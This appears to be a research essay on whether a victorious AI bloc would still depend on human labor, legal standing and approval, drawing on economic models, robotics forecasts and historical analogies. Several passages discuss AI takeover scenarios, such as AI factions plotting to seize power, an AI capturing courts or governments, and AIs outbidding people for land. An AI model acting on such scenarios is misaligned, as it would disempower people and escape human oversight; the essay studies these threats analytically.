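Mohseni assumes the opposite about the future, that AI's dependence on people will fade as its capability grows. He says this is not a result of his model. New tasks for people might keep appearing, in which case the dependence need not end. He offers horses as a warning, since the United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. American farmers competed with one another throughout, but competition gave none of them a reason to keep an animal whose work a tractor did better.

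Some evidence suggests that rulers' restraint depends on what people produce. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2020) examined how armed groups in eastern Congo responded to rising demand for two minerals. When demand rose for coltan, which is too bulky to hide, the groups settled at the mines, where they charged customs and provided protection. Gold is easy to hide, so when demand for it rose, they settled in and taxed the villages where miners spent their earnings. Welfare was higher where a militia or the Congolese army had settled in this way. This supports Thompson's argument as long as people have something worth taxing, but the armed groups in Congo couldn't replace the miners with machines.

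Whether dependence fades is therefore a question about technology that can't be answered with either model. θ also depends on how long the AI must operate without human help. A data center might run for a week with nobody in the building, but not for ten years without replacement parts.

### Would people be worth the cost of keeping them?

A common reason to expect human work to stay valuable is comparative advantage, the principle that trading with someone can be worthwhile even if they are worse at everything. Thompson relies on this principle. An AI might be better than people at producing zinc but have more valuable uses for its computing power, such as interstellar engineering. It would then leave zinc production to people and tax them.

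Mohseni accepts that comparative advantage means people add something, so θ is below 1. But they must add more than the share of resources they need. At θ = 0.97 in the example above, people would add 3% to the AI's output but need 10% of resources to be as well off as before. They would also have to keep other people from undercutting them. Mohseni's conclusion differs from Thompson's partly because people in Mohseni's model use land and energy that the AI could use itself, while keeping people in Thompson's model takes none of the AI's resources.

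If AI makes the economy so large that people need only a tiny part of it, this could help them a good deal while the AI still depends on them. If resources were 25 times as productive in human hands instead of 10, the sustaining share of 5% would give people a payoff of about 0.71, which is above their baseline even under a lone AI with nearly all the bargaining power. But once θ reaches 1, the AI no longer has to give people that share. Mohseni replies that the fact that people need so little doesn't give an indifferent AI a reason to keep them, because it still gives up something by leaving them anything. An AI with open-ended goals could always find a use for the land, food and energy that people need.

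An AI that doesn't need people might also leave them alone. Thompson thinks a self-sufficient AI would have "little reason to steal", though it could do great harm as a side effect, for example through pollution. People might then offer it something in return for doing less damage, if the two sides could easily agree on terms and enforce them. But people would need to have something the AI wanted, and a fully independent AI might want only resources such as their land and energy, which it could take without making a deal.

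Mohseni agrees that people would keep their baseline if the AI could get everything it wanted without touching what they have. But he thinks an AI with insatiable goals would want those resources too, and could get them without a war by outbidding people for land and energy. He is similarly doubtful about giving AIs legal rights to own property and make contracts, because such rights support trade only while the AI gains from trading.

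### Neither model has a contest to win

In Thompson's model, rival AIs cannot rob one another, and they remain neighbors forever. In Mohseni's Remark 9, AIs bid for a productive partner, and an AI that loses the bidding goes back to working alone, no worse off than if nobody had found a partner. Both models omit contest value because no AI in either can eliminate another.

Mohseni claims that competition sets the price of what people supply but doesn't create the demand for it. This is true of production, but a rivalry that one side can win creates some demand itself, partly because each bloc wants to keep people from helping the other.

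*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) models this motive. It begins with Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared other countries would get them. In 1994 Ukraine received $350 million in American economic aid and another $350 million for dismantling nuclear weapons, while Russia was thought to have canceled about $900 million of Ukraine's debts. In the model, a seller can collect money even from buyers who don't get the good. If a sale would hurt the losing buyers much more than it helped the winner, the seller earns the most by taking payments and selling to nobody.

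People could be in a similar position between two AI blocs. In the even contest described earlier, if a group joined one bloc, the other would lose winning chances worth about 45. Each bloc would therefore pay up to that amount to keep the group neutral. The group could collect about 91 from the two blocs without working for either, if it could credibly threaten to join the other side when one refused to pay.

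Two blocs that could produce everything they needed without people might still pay for political support, or to keep a rival from getting it, and these payments would not depend on θ. Both models leave them out, so they understate what people could be worth while a contest was undecided. They also understate how much people could lose when it ended, because the victor would have no rival to keep from gaining their support.

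## Would a victor still need human hands?

Miners, power plant crews and repair technicians could help a bloc by keeping its AI running, while soldiers and weapons makers could help it defeat a rival. Fighting and arms production would lose most of their value once the rivalry ended, but maintaining the AI would stay valuable until robots could do it more cheaply.

Some jobs have both contest value and lasting value. A data center that a bloc builds in a hurry is still useful after victory, but the extra pay for speed reflected contest value. Skills can also carry over, since someone who assembles military drones could assemble delivery drones.

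### When could AI run without human work?

AI is self-sufficient if it has enough robots, mines, factories and power plants to maintain and expand itself without human work. The idea comes from Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do. She asks whether AIs could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every person suddenly died. They would have to keep the power on, replace worn-out chips and eventually mine quartz and build new chip plants. In January 2026 she wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that this might be possible within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

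The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it will take much longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra later that year, he put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20% chance that it would never happen.

Lee doubts that today's humanoid robots have good enough hands. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can grip a fragile object without crushing it, which is much harder to engineer than walking or dancing. Cotra suspects that the main obstacle is the software controlling the robot, as it was for self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could quickly make existing robots useful. Lee accepts that clumsy hands would matter less if robots were cheap and reliable, because factories could fit their machines with bigger knobs.

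Lee is also concerned about repairs. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts, but a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week isn't worth buying. His example is Starship, a company whose delivery robots worked well when he saw them six years earlier. They still haven't spread everywhere, and he suspects maintenance and thin profit margins are part of the reason. This is only weak evidence about a victor, which might accept unprofitable robots to stop depending on people, though even a victor would gain nothing from a robot that took more work to repair than it performed.

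Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Cotra puts current production at roughly 10,000 humanoids a year. If production doubled every year and no robots wore out, there would be about 10 million after ten years and more than 100 million after fourteen. If production doubled every two years instead, there would be about 750,000 after ten years. Cotra thinks extrapolating would be justified once production of capable robots was clearly doubling, but she and Lee disagree about whether today's robots are the start of such a trend.

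Cotra also considers a route without humanoid robots, in which superintelligent AI might design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. Neither forecast comes from a formal model, and they differ largely because Cotra and Lee disagree about how far greater intelligence would speed up physical work.

In a later post, Planned Obsolescence describes three thresholds that an industry could cross on the way to full automation. The industry reaches adequacy when some production would continue even if all the people were removed. It reaches parity when removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing the people, and supremacy when removing the people would raise output. At supremacy, in Cotra's words, people are not worth "the cost of the food they need to stay alive".

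These thresholds correspond roughly to Mohseni's measure of independence, θ, which rises above zero at adequacy and reaches 1 by supremacy. A barely self-sufficient victor might have a θ of only 0.1. It could survive without people but would lose nine tenths of its output, so their work would still be very valuable to it.

### How many people would it need?

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI, and Lee agrees. They disagree about how far the number could fall before it reached zero. Cotra thinks a few thousand people might be enough if millions of robots did everything else. Lee expects the number to stay in the millions or tens of millions, because the tasks robots can't do are scattered around the world. For example, if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile.

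A victor that needed only 10,000 people could choose them from a world population of about 8 billion. Unless the work required rare skills, those willing to do it would undercut one another, as in Mohseni's model of an AI choosing among several human groups. Cotra adds that an AI could coerce a few thousand people or recruit them from willing defectors. Tens of millions of workers spread over many countries would be harder to coerce and could do far more damage by stopping work. A victor could therefore still need human labor even if most people had nothing to bargain with.

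AI could make workers both more productive and easier to replace. Cotra and Lee both imagine people wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them what to do, and Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its authors describe as rough, treats this AI-directed labor as the first stage of rapid growth in physical production. It estimates that output could rise about tenfold, because individual workers might become twice as productive, firms might be three times as well run, and the number of manual workers might double as people lost their office jobs.

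Workers guided by an AI through an earpiece might gain little from their labor, even though the bloc would gain a lot from it. If the AI supplies the skill, a former accountant can replace an experienced mechanic, and the mechanic can no longer charge for knowing what to do. Workers in chip plants may be able to charge for their know-how for longer, because much of it has never been written down.

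### From good robots to enough robots

In Forethought's second stage, robot factories build more robot factories without human workers. The stock of robots most recently took six years to double, but Forethought estimates that the first doublings in this stage would take about a year each. One of its methods is based on American factories, which each year produce about half the value of their buildings and equipment. They could therefore double their equipment in roughly two years if they made nothing else, and working day and night under better management could shorten this to about a year.

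The other method is to calculate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock and was twice as productive per hour could do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this to about a year because new factories are expensive and take time to build. In the third stage, which is much more speculative, very small machines would copy themselves, perhaps within days or weeks.

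More detailed estimates from 2026 use US government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to find the mix of industries that could expand fastest if robots and computers did all the work and the economy reinvested all its output. With no other new technology, such an economy would double in nine months to 1.2 years, depending on how close its plants came to running nonstop. If people consumed part of the output, doubling would take roughly 1.2 to 2.2 years. Without consumption, switching to cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and other production methods suited to robots might cut the doubling time to between four and eight months.

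These estimates assume that AI can already do every job, so they don't indicate when that will happen. They also describe an economy that has shifted heavily toward mining, metals and machinery, which would take the United States several years. Some critics think chip production would slow everything down, because chip plants are complex and have long lead times.

The estimates suggest how long human labor might remain useful after robots could match it. If the first capable robots could do only 1% of the physical work an AI bloc needed, and their number doubled every year, it would take nearly seven years before they could do all of it. A bloc that won at the start of that period would still need human workers for most of it, but the bloc and its workers would both know roughly when that need would end.

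### What could people earn once machines can do the work?

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what happens to wages when computers can do all economically valuable work and computing power keeps growing. His definition of computing power includes the energy and machines needed for physical tasks. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. His examples of likely bottlenecks include energy production, infrastructure maintenance and national security. Hospitality, the arts and the work of judges may be supplementary.

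In his model, AI eventually takes on all the bottleneck work, even the jobs in which people have a comparative advantage. If only people repaired power lines, the number of people would limit repairs while everything else grew. The value of further repairs would rise until it was worth diverting computing power to them. People could keep repairing power lines alongside the AI, but growth would no longer depend on them.

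When all work is a bottleneck, the economy's output approaches

A × (Q + H),

where Q is the total amount of computing, H is the amount it would take to reproduce all human work, and A is what one unit of computing produces. Human work has become an addition to the computing supply. A worker earns the value of the computing that their work saves. If the computers and machines that could replace an electrician for an hour would otherwise produce $10 worth of goods, the electrician earns $10 an hour. Supplementary jobs that AI leaves to people pay less than this, since otherwise AI would take them over.

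Labor's share of income is H / (Q + H), where H is the computing power equivalent to human labor and Q is the computing power of machines. The share tends to zero as Q grows. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, and that all the world's computers now perform about 10²¹ and might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. At the upper estimate for the brain, 8 billion people are equivalent to 8 × 10²⁷ operations per second. Labor's share would fall below 1% when computers reached about 10³⁰, a billion times their present level. It would fall sooner if AI could do the same jobs with less computing than a brain, as it already does for many tasks.

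Pay doesn't have to fall when labor's share of income shrinks. Restrepo shows that total wages in his model end up at least as high as before AI, because people could always set up a separate economy without it and earn what they used to. How wages change along the way depends on what limits automation. If computing is scarce, they adjust gradually. If AI can't yet do certain jobs, the people who do them may earn a large premium, then lose it suddenly when AI becomes capable of the work. The last human repair crews at a data center could be in that position.

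Restrepo's conclusion relies on property rights and competitive markets. In his analysis, workers earn the full value of what they add because employers compete for them and nobody can force them to work for less. A victor that was the only employer could pay them less. In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) raise a related doubt, that the owners of AI could become so politically powerful that workers would no longer earn what they contribute.

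### Would the wage cover food, energy and land?

In the input-output estimates, the robots and computing that replace a worker cost roughly 8% of the worker's present wage. For someone who earns $30 an hour, that is $2.40 an hour, or about $4,800 for a 2,000-hour year. That money might buy more than it does today, because robots would also make many goods cheaper. But robots couldn't make more land the way they make more goods, and people need land for food and housing.

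The human body runs on about 100 watts from food, while the robots and computing that replace one full-time worker would use about 350 watts, on the assumptions behind the 2026 estimates. But growing food uses land much less efficiently than generating solar power. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person, and solar panels on that much land could produce 10 to 20 kilowatts on average, enough to power replacements for roughly 30 to 60 workers.

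This comparison exaggerates the early conflict, because solar panels can go in deserts, where crops don't grow. A victor would have little reason to take farmland until it had used up most of the cheaper sites. But if it kept expanding, land would become more valuable as the economy grew, while wages would stay tied to the cost of computing. Feeding a person could eventually cost more than that person could earn.

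Restrepo argues that total wages cannot fall, but he acknowledges that this assumes computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land or energy is scarce too, a separate human economy has to compete with the AI economy for it. He expects the damage to be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of both, and he points out that people own the land and would receive the rent. Thompson and colleagues add that more human or computer work can't readily replace minerals such as rare earths either. People who owned enough land could live on its rent even if their labor earned very little, but only if a victor respected their ownership.

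### Soldiers and what they gained

Wars between states show what can happen to the value of labor that a government wants mainly to defeat a rival. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) presents figures on the armed forces of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. Their average size rose from about 180,000 in the eighteenth century to 2.8 million in the twentieth.

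The study attributes the change largely to railways. Earlier armies had to find much of their food on the land they crossed, so an army of millions would soon have starved. The study compared each country with itself over time and found that wartime forces were about 2 million larger after 1859, when railways first played a significant part in a war. The share of the population in uniform rose by about two percentage points, which is more than the average share for the eighteenth century. The French Revolution, which many historians credit with inventing the mass army, made no clear difference across the great powers as a group.

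After 1970, when cruise missiles and other precision weapons were becoming practical, the share of people in uniform fell back to about its level before 1859. The Cold War lasted for another two decades, so technology seems to have reduced the demand for soldiers before the rivalry ended. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on railways, because great powers fought few wars after 1970 and other changes could have contributed to the decline. Onorato and colleagues cite evidence that governments expecting war mostly took control of existing railways instead of building more track, so the demand for large armies probably doesn't explain the growth of railways.

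Mass armies also seem to have won better terms for ordinary citizens. In *The Conscription of Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage (2010) argue that mobilizing for mass warfare led to demands for heavier taxes on the rich. It seemed fair that a state that conscripted the poor to fight should also take more money from the rich. According to *Taxation as Compensation*, The New Rambler's review of their later book, the top income tax rate rose from 4% in 1913 to 63% in 1920 in advanced economies that mobilized for the First World War, but only modestly elsewhere.

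Inheritance taxes followed a similar pattern. *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, a later paper by the same two political scientists, compares how these taxes changed between 1816 and 2000 in countries that did and did not mobilize for war or extend the vote. Mass mobilization explained the large increases much better than the right to vote did. This suggests that people gained more from a government that needed them to fight than from being able to vote it out.

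Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, studied up to 18 countries and concluded that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only where the rich lacked the economic resources to prevent it. The owners of a leading AI bloc would probably have such resources. The argument that mass warfare raises taxes on the rich also depends on fairness, which mattered to governments and voters who shared a country with the soldiers. An AI with no concern for fairness might offer people only enough to keep them from leaving or joining its rival.

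Some of the gains outlasted the need for soldiers. The 63% rate dates from two years after the armistice, and top rates remained high for decades after the Second World War. But in *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, Scheve did not expect such rates to return, because drones and professional soldiers were more likely than mass armies to fight future wars. Laws passed during a contest may still benefit people after their help has lost its value, but they then have much less leverage to defend those laws.

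A victor might still want some armed people to police the population of a defeated bloc, which could resist. This work would remain valuable after the rivalry ended, but it is unlikely to require armies of millions, and an AI able to defeat another bloc would probably have machines that could do most of it.

### Women's war work in the United States

During the Second World War, American employers hired millions of women to make weapons and to replace men who had joined the armed forces. Three studies of what happened afterward reach somewhat different conclusions.

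In *The Role of World War II in the Rise of Women's Employment*, the economic historian Claudia Goldin (1991) used surveys from 1944 and 1951 that asked women about their past jobs. About half of the married women working in 1950 had already been working in 1940. More than half of those who had started during the decade did so after the war, and about half of the women who entered work during the war had stopped working by 1950. Women's employment rose over the decade, but wartime jobs directly accounted for only a modest part of the increase.

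Acemoglu, Autor and Lyle (2004), in *Women, War, and Wages*, found a more lasting effect. They compared states by the share of eligible men who had served, which ranged from 41 to 54%. Women worked more in 1950 in the states that had sent more men, but not in 1940. They interpret this as a change in women's willingness to work, and they found that the larger supply of female workers lowered women's wages. The war may therefore have increased the number of women looking for jobs without increasing employers' demand for them.

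*The Rise and Fall of Female Labor Force Participation During World War II in the United States* (Evan Rose, 2018) examines local employment records from the war years. War production drew women into work, but most of the increase in their employment disappeared soon after the war, when the government canceled contracts and veterans returned. This fits Goldin's findings better than the idea that the war permanently changed what employers wanted.

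When the fighting stopped, these women's factories lost their main customer, which ended the contest value of their work. At the same time, returning veterans could do many of the same jobs, and employers often preferred them. If no man had come home, a woman building bombers would probably still have lost her job, but a woman driving a bus might have kept hers because the city still needed buses. After an AI victory, robots could compete with human workers as the veterans did, but unlike the veterans, they would keep getting cheaper.

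The comparison is limited because the United States was a democracy and the women remained citizens with families and votes. The American economy also grew rapidly after the war and created office and service jobs that suited many of them. People who lost war work under an AI victor might find no comparable jobs if AI could do that work too.

### If victory comes first

If one bloc wins before it is self-sufficient, it will still need people to run mines, repair power lines and replace parts. It may need more of them than before if the fighting has damaged power grids or chip plants. Cotra thinks AI could plausibly take control of the world while still depending on people for important physical tasks. A bloc that wins after becoming self-sufficient may still benefit from human labor, but it can manage without it.

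Cotra's forecast implies that the victor would probably still need human labor if the rivalry ended in 2030, but probably not if it ended in 2040. Lee's forecast implies that the victor would probably still need it in either case. However, the date of victory may itself depend on the physical abilities of AI that both are forecasting. A bloc that no longer had to wait for human workers could expand its factories and armies faster than one that did, and Forethought expects that a country leading in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive military and economic advantage. The winner may therefore be a bloc that has already stopped needing human labor.

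Rivalry also gives each bloc a reason to automate sooner. Suppose two countries start with equally large automated economies that could grow at a continuous rate of 80% a year. One reinvests all its output, and the other consumes half. After two years, the first produces more than twice as much as the second. A bloc that fed and housed millions of workers would give up some of this growth, so it would want to replace them as soon as robots cost less. Cotra expects AI companies and chip manufacturers to race to automate even without a war. She thinks regulation and physical obstacles would delay them by no more than a couple of years once the technology was ready.

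A very short contest could leave the victor still dependent on human workers, because a robot factory that took a year to build would be of little use if the contest was likely to end within months. The pressure to automate quickly would ease after an early victory, but the victor would still have reasons to continue, since robots might be cheaper and workers who could shut down its power supply would be a danger to it. A long contest might bring workers many years of high pay, but the eventual winner would also have more time to automate their work.

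## Would a victor still need people who can own, sign and sue?

A bloc that needs electricians has to hire them through a person or a company, because no AI can yet employ anyone in its own name. An AI can draft the contract, negotiate the wage and schedule the payments, but it can't be the employer. Whether a victor would still need a person or company in that role depends more on whether it has to obey courts it doesn't control than on whether it has a rival.

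### What an AI can't do in law

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) explains that in the United States, an AI is currently the property of the company that made it and can't make an enforceable contract. If someone promises to pay an AI and then refuses, the AI can't sue. If they do pay, the AI's owner can take the money. The owner can also forbid the deal or delete the AI for attempting it. Software that holds the key to a cryptocurrency wallet may control the money in practice, but it isn't the legal owner.

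A company fills these gaps. It owns the data center, its officers open the bank account, and anyone the AI harms can sue it. Companies aren't human either, and Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, notes that American law also treats municipalities and ships as legal persons. Under the dominant theory, a legal person is anything that the law gives rights or duties. A legislature could therefore make an AI a legal person without deciding whether it is conscious.

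People who only signed documents would probably earn very little. Almost any adult can register a company, often for a few hundred dollars, so they would undercut one another like the interchangeable groups in Mohseni's model. Taking on liability is worth more. If an AI had a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million in damage, someone with that much to lose would want at least $100,000 a year to accept liability for it. A person with no assets might accept less, but suppliers would have little reason to trust a contract that person signed.

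### State laws against AI personhood

The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022) made Idaho the first state to rule out legal personhood for AI. It also denies personhood to nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and the environment. Liebman recounts that Representative Tammy Nichols, who introduced the proposal, warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots.

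The Utah Legislature (2024) barred any government body in Utah from granting legal personhood to an AI or recognizing it in one, including the kind of personhood that companies have. The ban applies to courts as well as lawmakers, according to KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback*, though a later legislature could repeal it.

Tennessee followed in April 2026. According to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy, "person" in the state's code no longer includes AI, software, computer hardware or any machine. One reason the bill's sponsors gave, in Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), was that companies had begun appointing AI-powered robots as chief executives.

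*Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a 2026 survey of these bills, counts twelve states that have considered one and four that have passed one. The four include North Dakota, but Liebman points out that legislators there removed the ban before passing the bill, leaving only a general definition of "person".

Other states may join them. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026 (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026). Ohio's House Bill 469 is meant to stop people from blaming an AI for what they did with it (Evans, *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, 2025). BeInCrypto reports that the bill would also prevent an AI from owning property or serving as an officer, director or manager. Fox News describes a similar bill in Missouri. In September 2026, a Kentucky legislator proposed a law that AI is neither a person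 nor a shield against criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

The survey finds that the main motives for these laws are religious belief, child safety and keeping people accountable for harm. The laws also protect human bargaining power, though that isn't one of the main motives, because they reserve legal standing for people and the organizations they create. This protection is limited because American states generally recognize companies formed in other states, so a bloc could look for the most permissive state.

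### Could software control a company?

The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that American company law may already give software most of what it would gain from legal personhood. Someone sets up a limited liability company with an operating agreement that commits it to do whatever a particular program decides, then withdraws, leaving the company with no owners. The program then controls a company that can still own property, sign contracts and sue. Some states dissolve a company that has no owners, but two such companies might avoid this by owning each other.

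Critics reply that legislators never intended this and that courts could read the statutes more narrowly. A practical obstacle is that banks generally have to identify the people behind a company before opening an account for it.

The new state laws don't clearly rule this out, because the legal person would be the company, not the software. Idaho's law, as *Idaho Legislation* reproduces it, preserves the status of companies and other entities that the state recognized before July 2022. Linda Halsey, whom Liebman cites, argues that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because the ban conflicts with the legal status of "autonomous corporations" that operate through AI. Ohio's proposed ban on AI managers would be a more direct obstacle. Under that ban, a company would need a human director, but it could appoint one who always did what the AI advised, and that person would be easy to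 replace.

### The case for letting AIs own property and make contracts

Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AIs legal rights would make people safer. They begin with a case where people and an AI have conflicting goals and each could try to destroy or disempower the other. In their example, each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if both hold back and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000.

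A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because the winner of a war could capture or destroy the courts meant to enforce it. But courts could enforce small deals, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time. For this, AIs would need the right to make contracts, own what they earned and sue anyone who deliberately damaged them. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has gained just over 5,000, more than it could have gained by attacking.

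This calculation gives a trade in the distant future the same value as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later trades would generally just mean more trades were needed, but their own numbers don't support this. Endless trade is worth 3 / (1 − δ) by the formula that Thompson's model uses for skimming forever, where δ is now the AI's patience from one trade to the next. That exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, the AI would have to value next year's trades at about 80% or more of this year's. With one a week, it would need about 97%. A less patient AI would do better by attacking, however long the trade could continue. The AI in the earlier example, with a 30% chance each year of losing its people to a rival, would not be patient enough even with daily trades. The payoffs are only illustrative, but the example shows that legal rights might do least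 to keep the peace while a contest between AI blocs was undecided.

Even a patient AI might attack if it expected people to attack first. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and suggest that granting AIs rights could reassure them that people intend to cooperate.

They limit their argument to what they call moderate-power AIs, which could threaten people but would suffer real losses in a war and still gain from trade. They set aside high-power AIs, which could defeat people with almost no losses or would gain nothing from trading with them. They write that "we are dead either way" with high-power AIs, so granting or withholding rights makes no difference.

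A victor could belong to either group. If it still relied on human repair crews, as it might after an early victory, it would have a reason to trade. If it had automated their work too, it would be close to the high-power case. Rights could help an AI move into the high-power group by letting it earn money to buy weapons or improve itself. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on self-improvement without human oversight and a requirement to share information with regulators.

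Their proposal would also end people's monopoly on legal standing, even if no bloc won. They want AIs to have these rights by the time the first moderate-power system arrives, and would rather grant them too early than too late. Once AIs could sign for themselves, neither a victor nor two competing blocs would need people to do it. People might lose little, since signatures are cheap, and they would gain the ability to make enforceable deals with AIs for their labor and other goods. But Mohseni objected that this gain would last only while people had something else to sell.

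### Would AI factions deal with people or with each other?

People can also make promises that courts will enforce. This could matter if several AI factions were considering a joint takeover, since one of them might do better by warning people about the others in return for a promised reward.

One argument for dealing with people is that an AI might trust their promises more than those of other AIs. A group of AIs plotting to seize power would be planning to lie and break the law, so each would have reason to doubt the others' promises. Revolutionaries have often turned on one another after overthrowing the law that restrained them. People could offer payment through courts they intended to keep. A few people with enough money could make the offer without everyone's agreement, and they might not have to give up much if the AI gained less and less from each additional resource.

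The opposing argument is that AIs wouldn't have to trust one another, because they could arrange for each to keep some power over the others after a takeover, for example by controlling weapons or factories. People might also fail to make good offers even if such offers would work. If the AIs were much more intelligent than people, people might not be able to tell which faction was honest when each accused the others.

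A reward paid in cryptocurrency might satisfy an AI with modest goals, and a few people could arrange that without changing the law. An AI that wanted a large share of all future resources would need lasting rights or some power of its own, which would probably require a government's support. A later government might take those rights away.

An enforceable promise therefore seems most useful before a takeover, and only to a faction that expects human institutions to survive. If the takeover succeeds, people can no longer use the courts to keep their promise. An AI that thinks the plot will probably succeed has little reason to accept even a sincere offer.

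### Whose courts?

Legal standing is useful only when courts recognize it and others obey those courts. Salib and Goldstein give the example of merchants in Portugal during the Inquisition, which could imprison them and seize all their property. Their lenders then had no way to recover their money, so foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with them. The merchants in Portugal could still sign contracts, but their signatures were worth much less because an authority outside the ordinary courts could make the contracts worthless.

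During a contest, the AI blocs would probably operate in countries whose governments could seize a data center or cut off its power. A bloc would need someone who could own property there and buy what it needed. It might also want people to sue its rival or ask a court to freeze the rival's accounts. After a victory, those lawsuits would no longer be useful, but the victor would still need a legal person to buy electricity, provided it still had to obey human courts.

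If the victor controlled the courts, it could have them recognize it as the owner of whatever it wanted. It might leave human law in place because people were used to obeying it, but it could do that without paying anyone to sign on its behalf. People's legal standing therefore loses its value when an AI gains control over the law, which may happen before or after its last rival disappears. A bloc could defeat every other AI and still be subject to a human government, or it could take over a government while a rival survived elsewhere.

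AIs might also deal with each other without relying on human law. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, suggests that they could pool money through cryptocurrency and use cyberattacks to punish rule-breakers. They might later set up their own police and collect taxes. Two rival blocs could do this without either winning, and they would then need people who can own, sign and sue only for dealings with humans.

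It is unclear how much law AIs would need. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson found that neighbors in close-knit communities often settle disputes through informal norms and reputation rather than law. Salib and Goldstein reply that an economy of many strangers needs formal rules, and they expect the AI economy to be one. A victor made up of a few closely coordinated systems might be more like Ellickson's neighbors. Even if it needed courts, it could staff them with AIs.

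### Renting a local owner in the United Arab Emirates

Until 2021, Emirati citizens had to own at least 51% of most foreign businesses operating in the United Arab Emirates outside its free zones. Many foreign investors put up all the money and used side agreements to keep control and most of the profit. The local owner, known as a sponsor, commonly received a fixed annual fee. The agreements were private, so there is no reliable figure for what a typical sponsor earned.

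Sponsors could charge for their nationality because the law made it scarce, as only about a tenth of the country's residents were citizens. They also had some power over the investors, because the sponsor owned most of the company on paper and it was doubtful whether a court would uphold the side agreement. A person who held title to an AI's data center would have even more power, since the AI couldn't sue if that person sold the data center.

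In 2021, the government dropped the sponsor requirement for most kinds of business, though it kept restrictions in sectors such as defense and telecommunications. Dubai opened more than 1,000 activities to full foreign ownership. New companies in those fields no longer needed a sponsor, and existing ones could renegotiate with their sponsors or buy them out. Sponsors who had supplied only their nationality no longer had anything to sell, unlike those who brought in customers or understood the local market.

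The sponsors lost their privilege because the Emirates were competing with other countries for foreign investment and the rule deterred investors, not because a rivalry had ended. Governments that wanted AI blocs to build data centers on their territory might similarly offer AIs legal standing, so competition between governments could end people's monopoly on it before the blocs' rivalry ended.

The comparison is a weaker guide to what would happen after an AI victory. Foreign investors could lobby to change the law but couldn't change it themselves, whereas a victor might be able to. The sponsors who lost their fees were also still citizens of a rich country whose government had its own reasons to look after them.

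## Would a victor still need human approval?

A victor that controlled the courts could have them declare it the owner of everything, but people might still regard it as a thief. Whether that would matter to the victor depends on what it wanted their approval for.

During a contest, human approval can win over outsiders, such as a neutral government deciding which bloc may buy its chips. This benefit ends with the contest, because outsiders then have no opponent left to help. Approval also leads people to obey a ruler without being forced, which is useful to any ruler who depends on them. Finally, a source of authority that every member of a ruling coalition recognizes can settle which of them is in charge. A victor might still want obedience and agreement on who leads, though it might find easier ways to get them.

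### The price of a vote on the Security Council

Some of the best measurements of what governments pay for outside approval come from the United Nations Security Council, which can authorize sanctions and war. Five countries have permanent seats and a veto. Ten others hold temporary seats for two-year terms and can't immediately stand for another. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, found that between 1946 and 2001, American aid to developing countries was 59% higher while they held one of these temporary seats than when the same countries were off the council.

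A country whose influence was growing might win both a seat and more aid, so the economists also looked at the timing. Aid was no higher than usual in the year before a country's election. It rose in the election year, stayed up during the two-year term and then fell almost to its earlier level.

They also divided the years into three groups by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the council. Members received essentially no extra aid in the quietest years, but nearly 170% more, or about $45 million for a typical member, in the most newsworthy ones. Countries campaign for seats years in advance, so they could hardly have timed their terms to coincide with a crisis. Controlling for national income, which reduces the sample, lowers the estimate to about 110%, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

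The payments are surprisingly large for countries with so little voting power. A resolution needs nine votes and no veto. By a measure closely related to the Shapley value, each permanent member has 19.6% of the power and each rotating member has less than 0.2%. If the United States had wanted only to pass resolutions, it would have had little reason to pay the rotating members much. It may also have wanted a broad majority, which makes a war look more legitimate to other governments and to voters at home.

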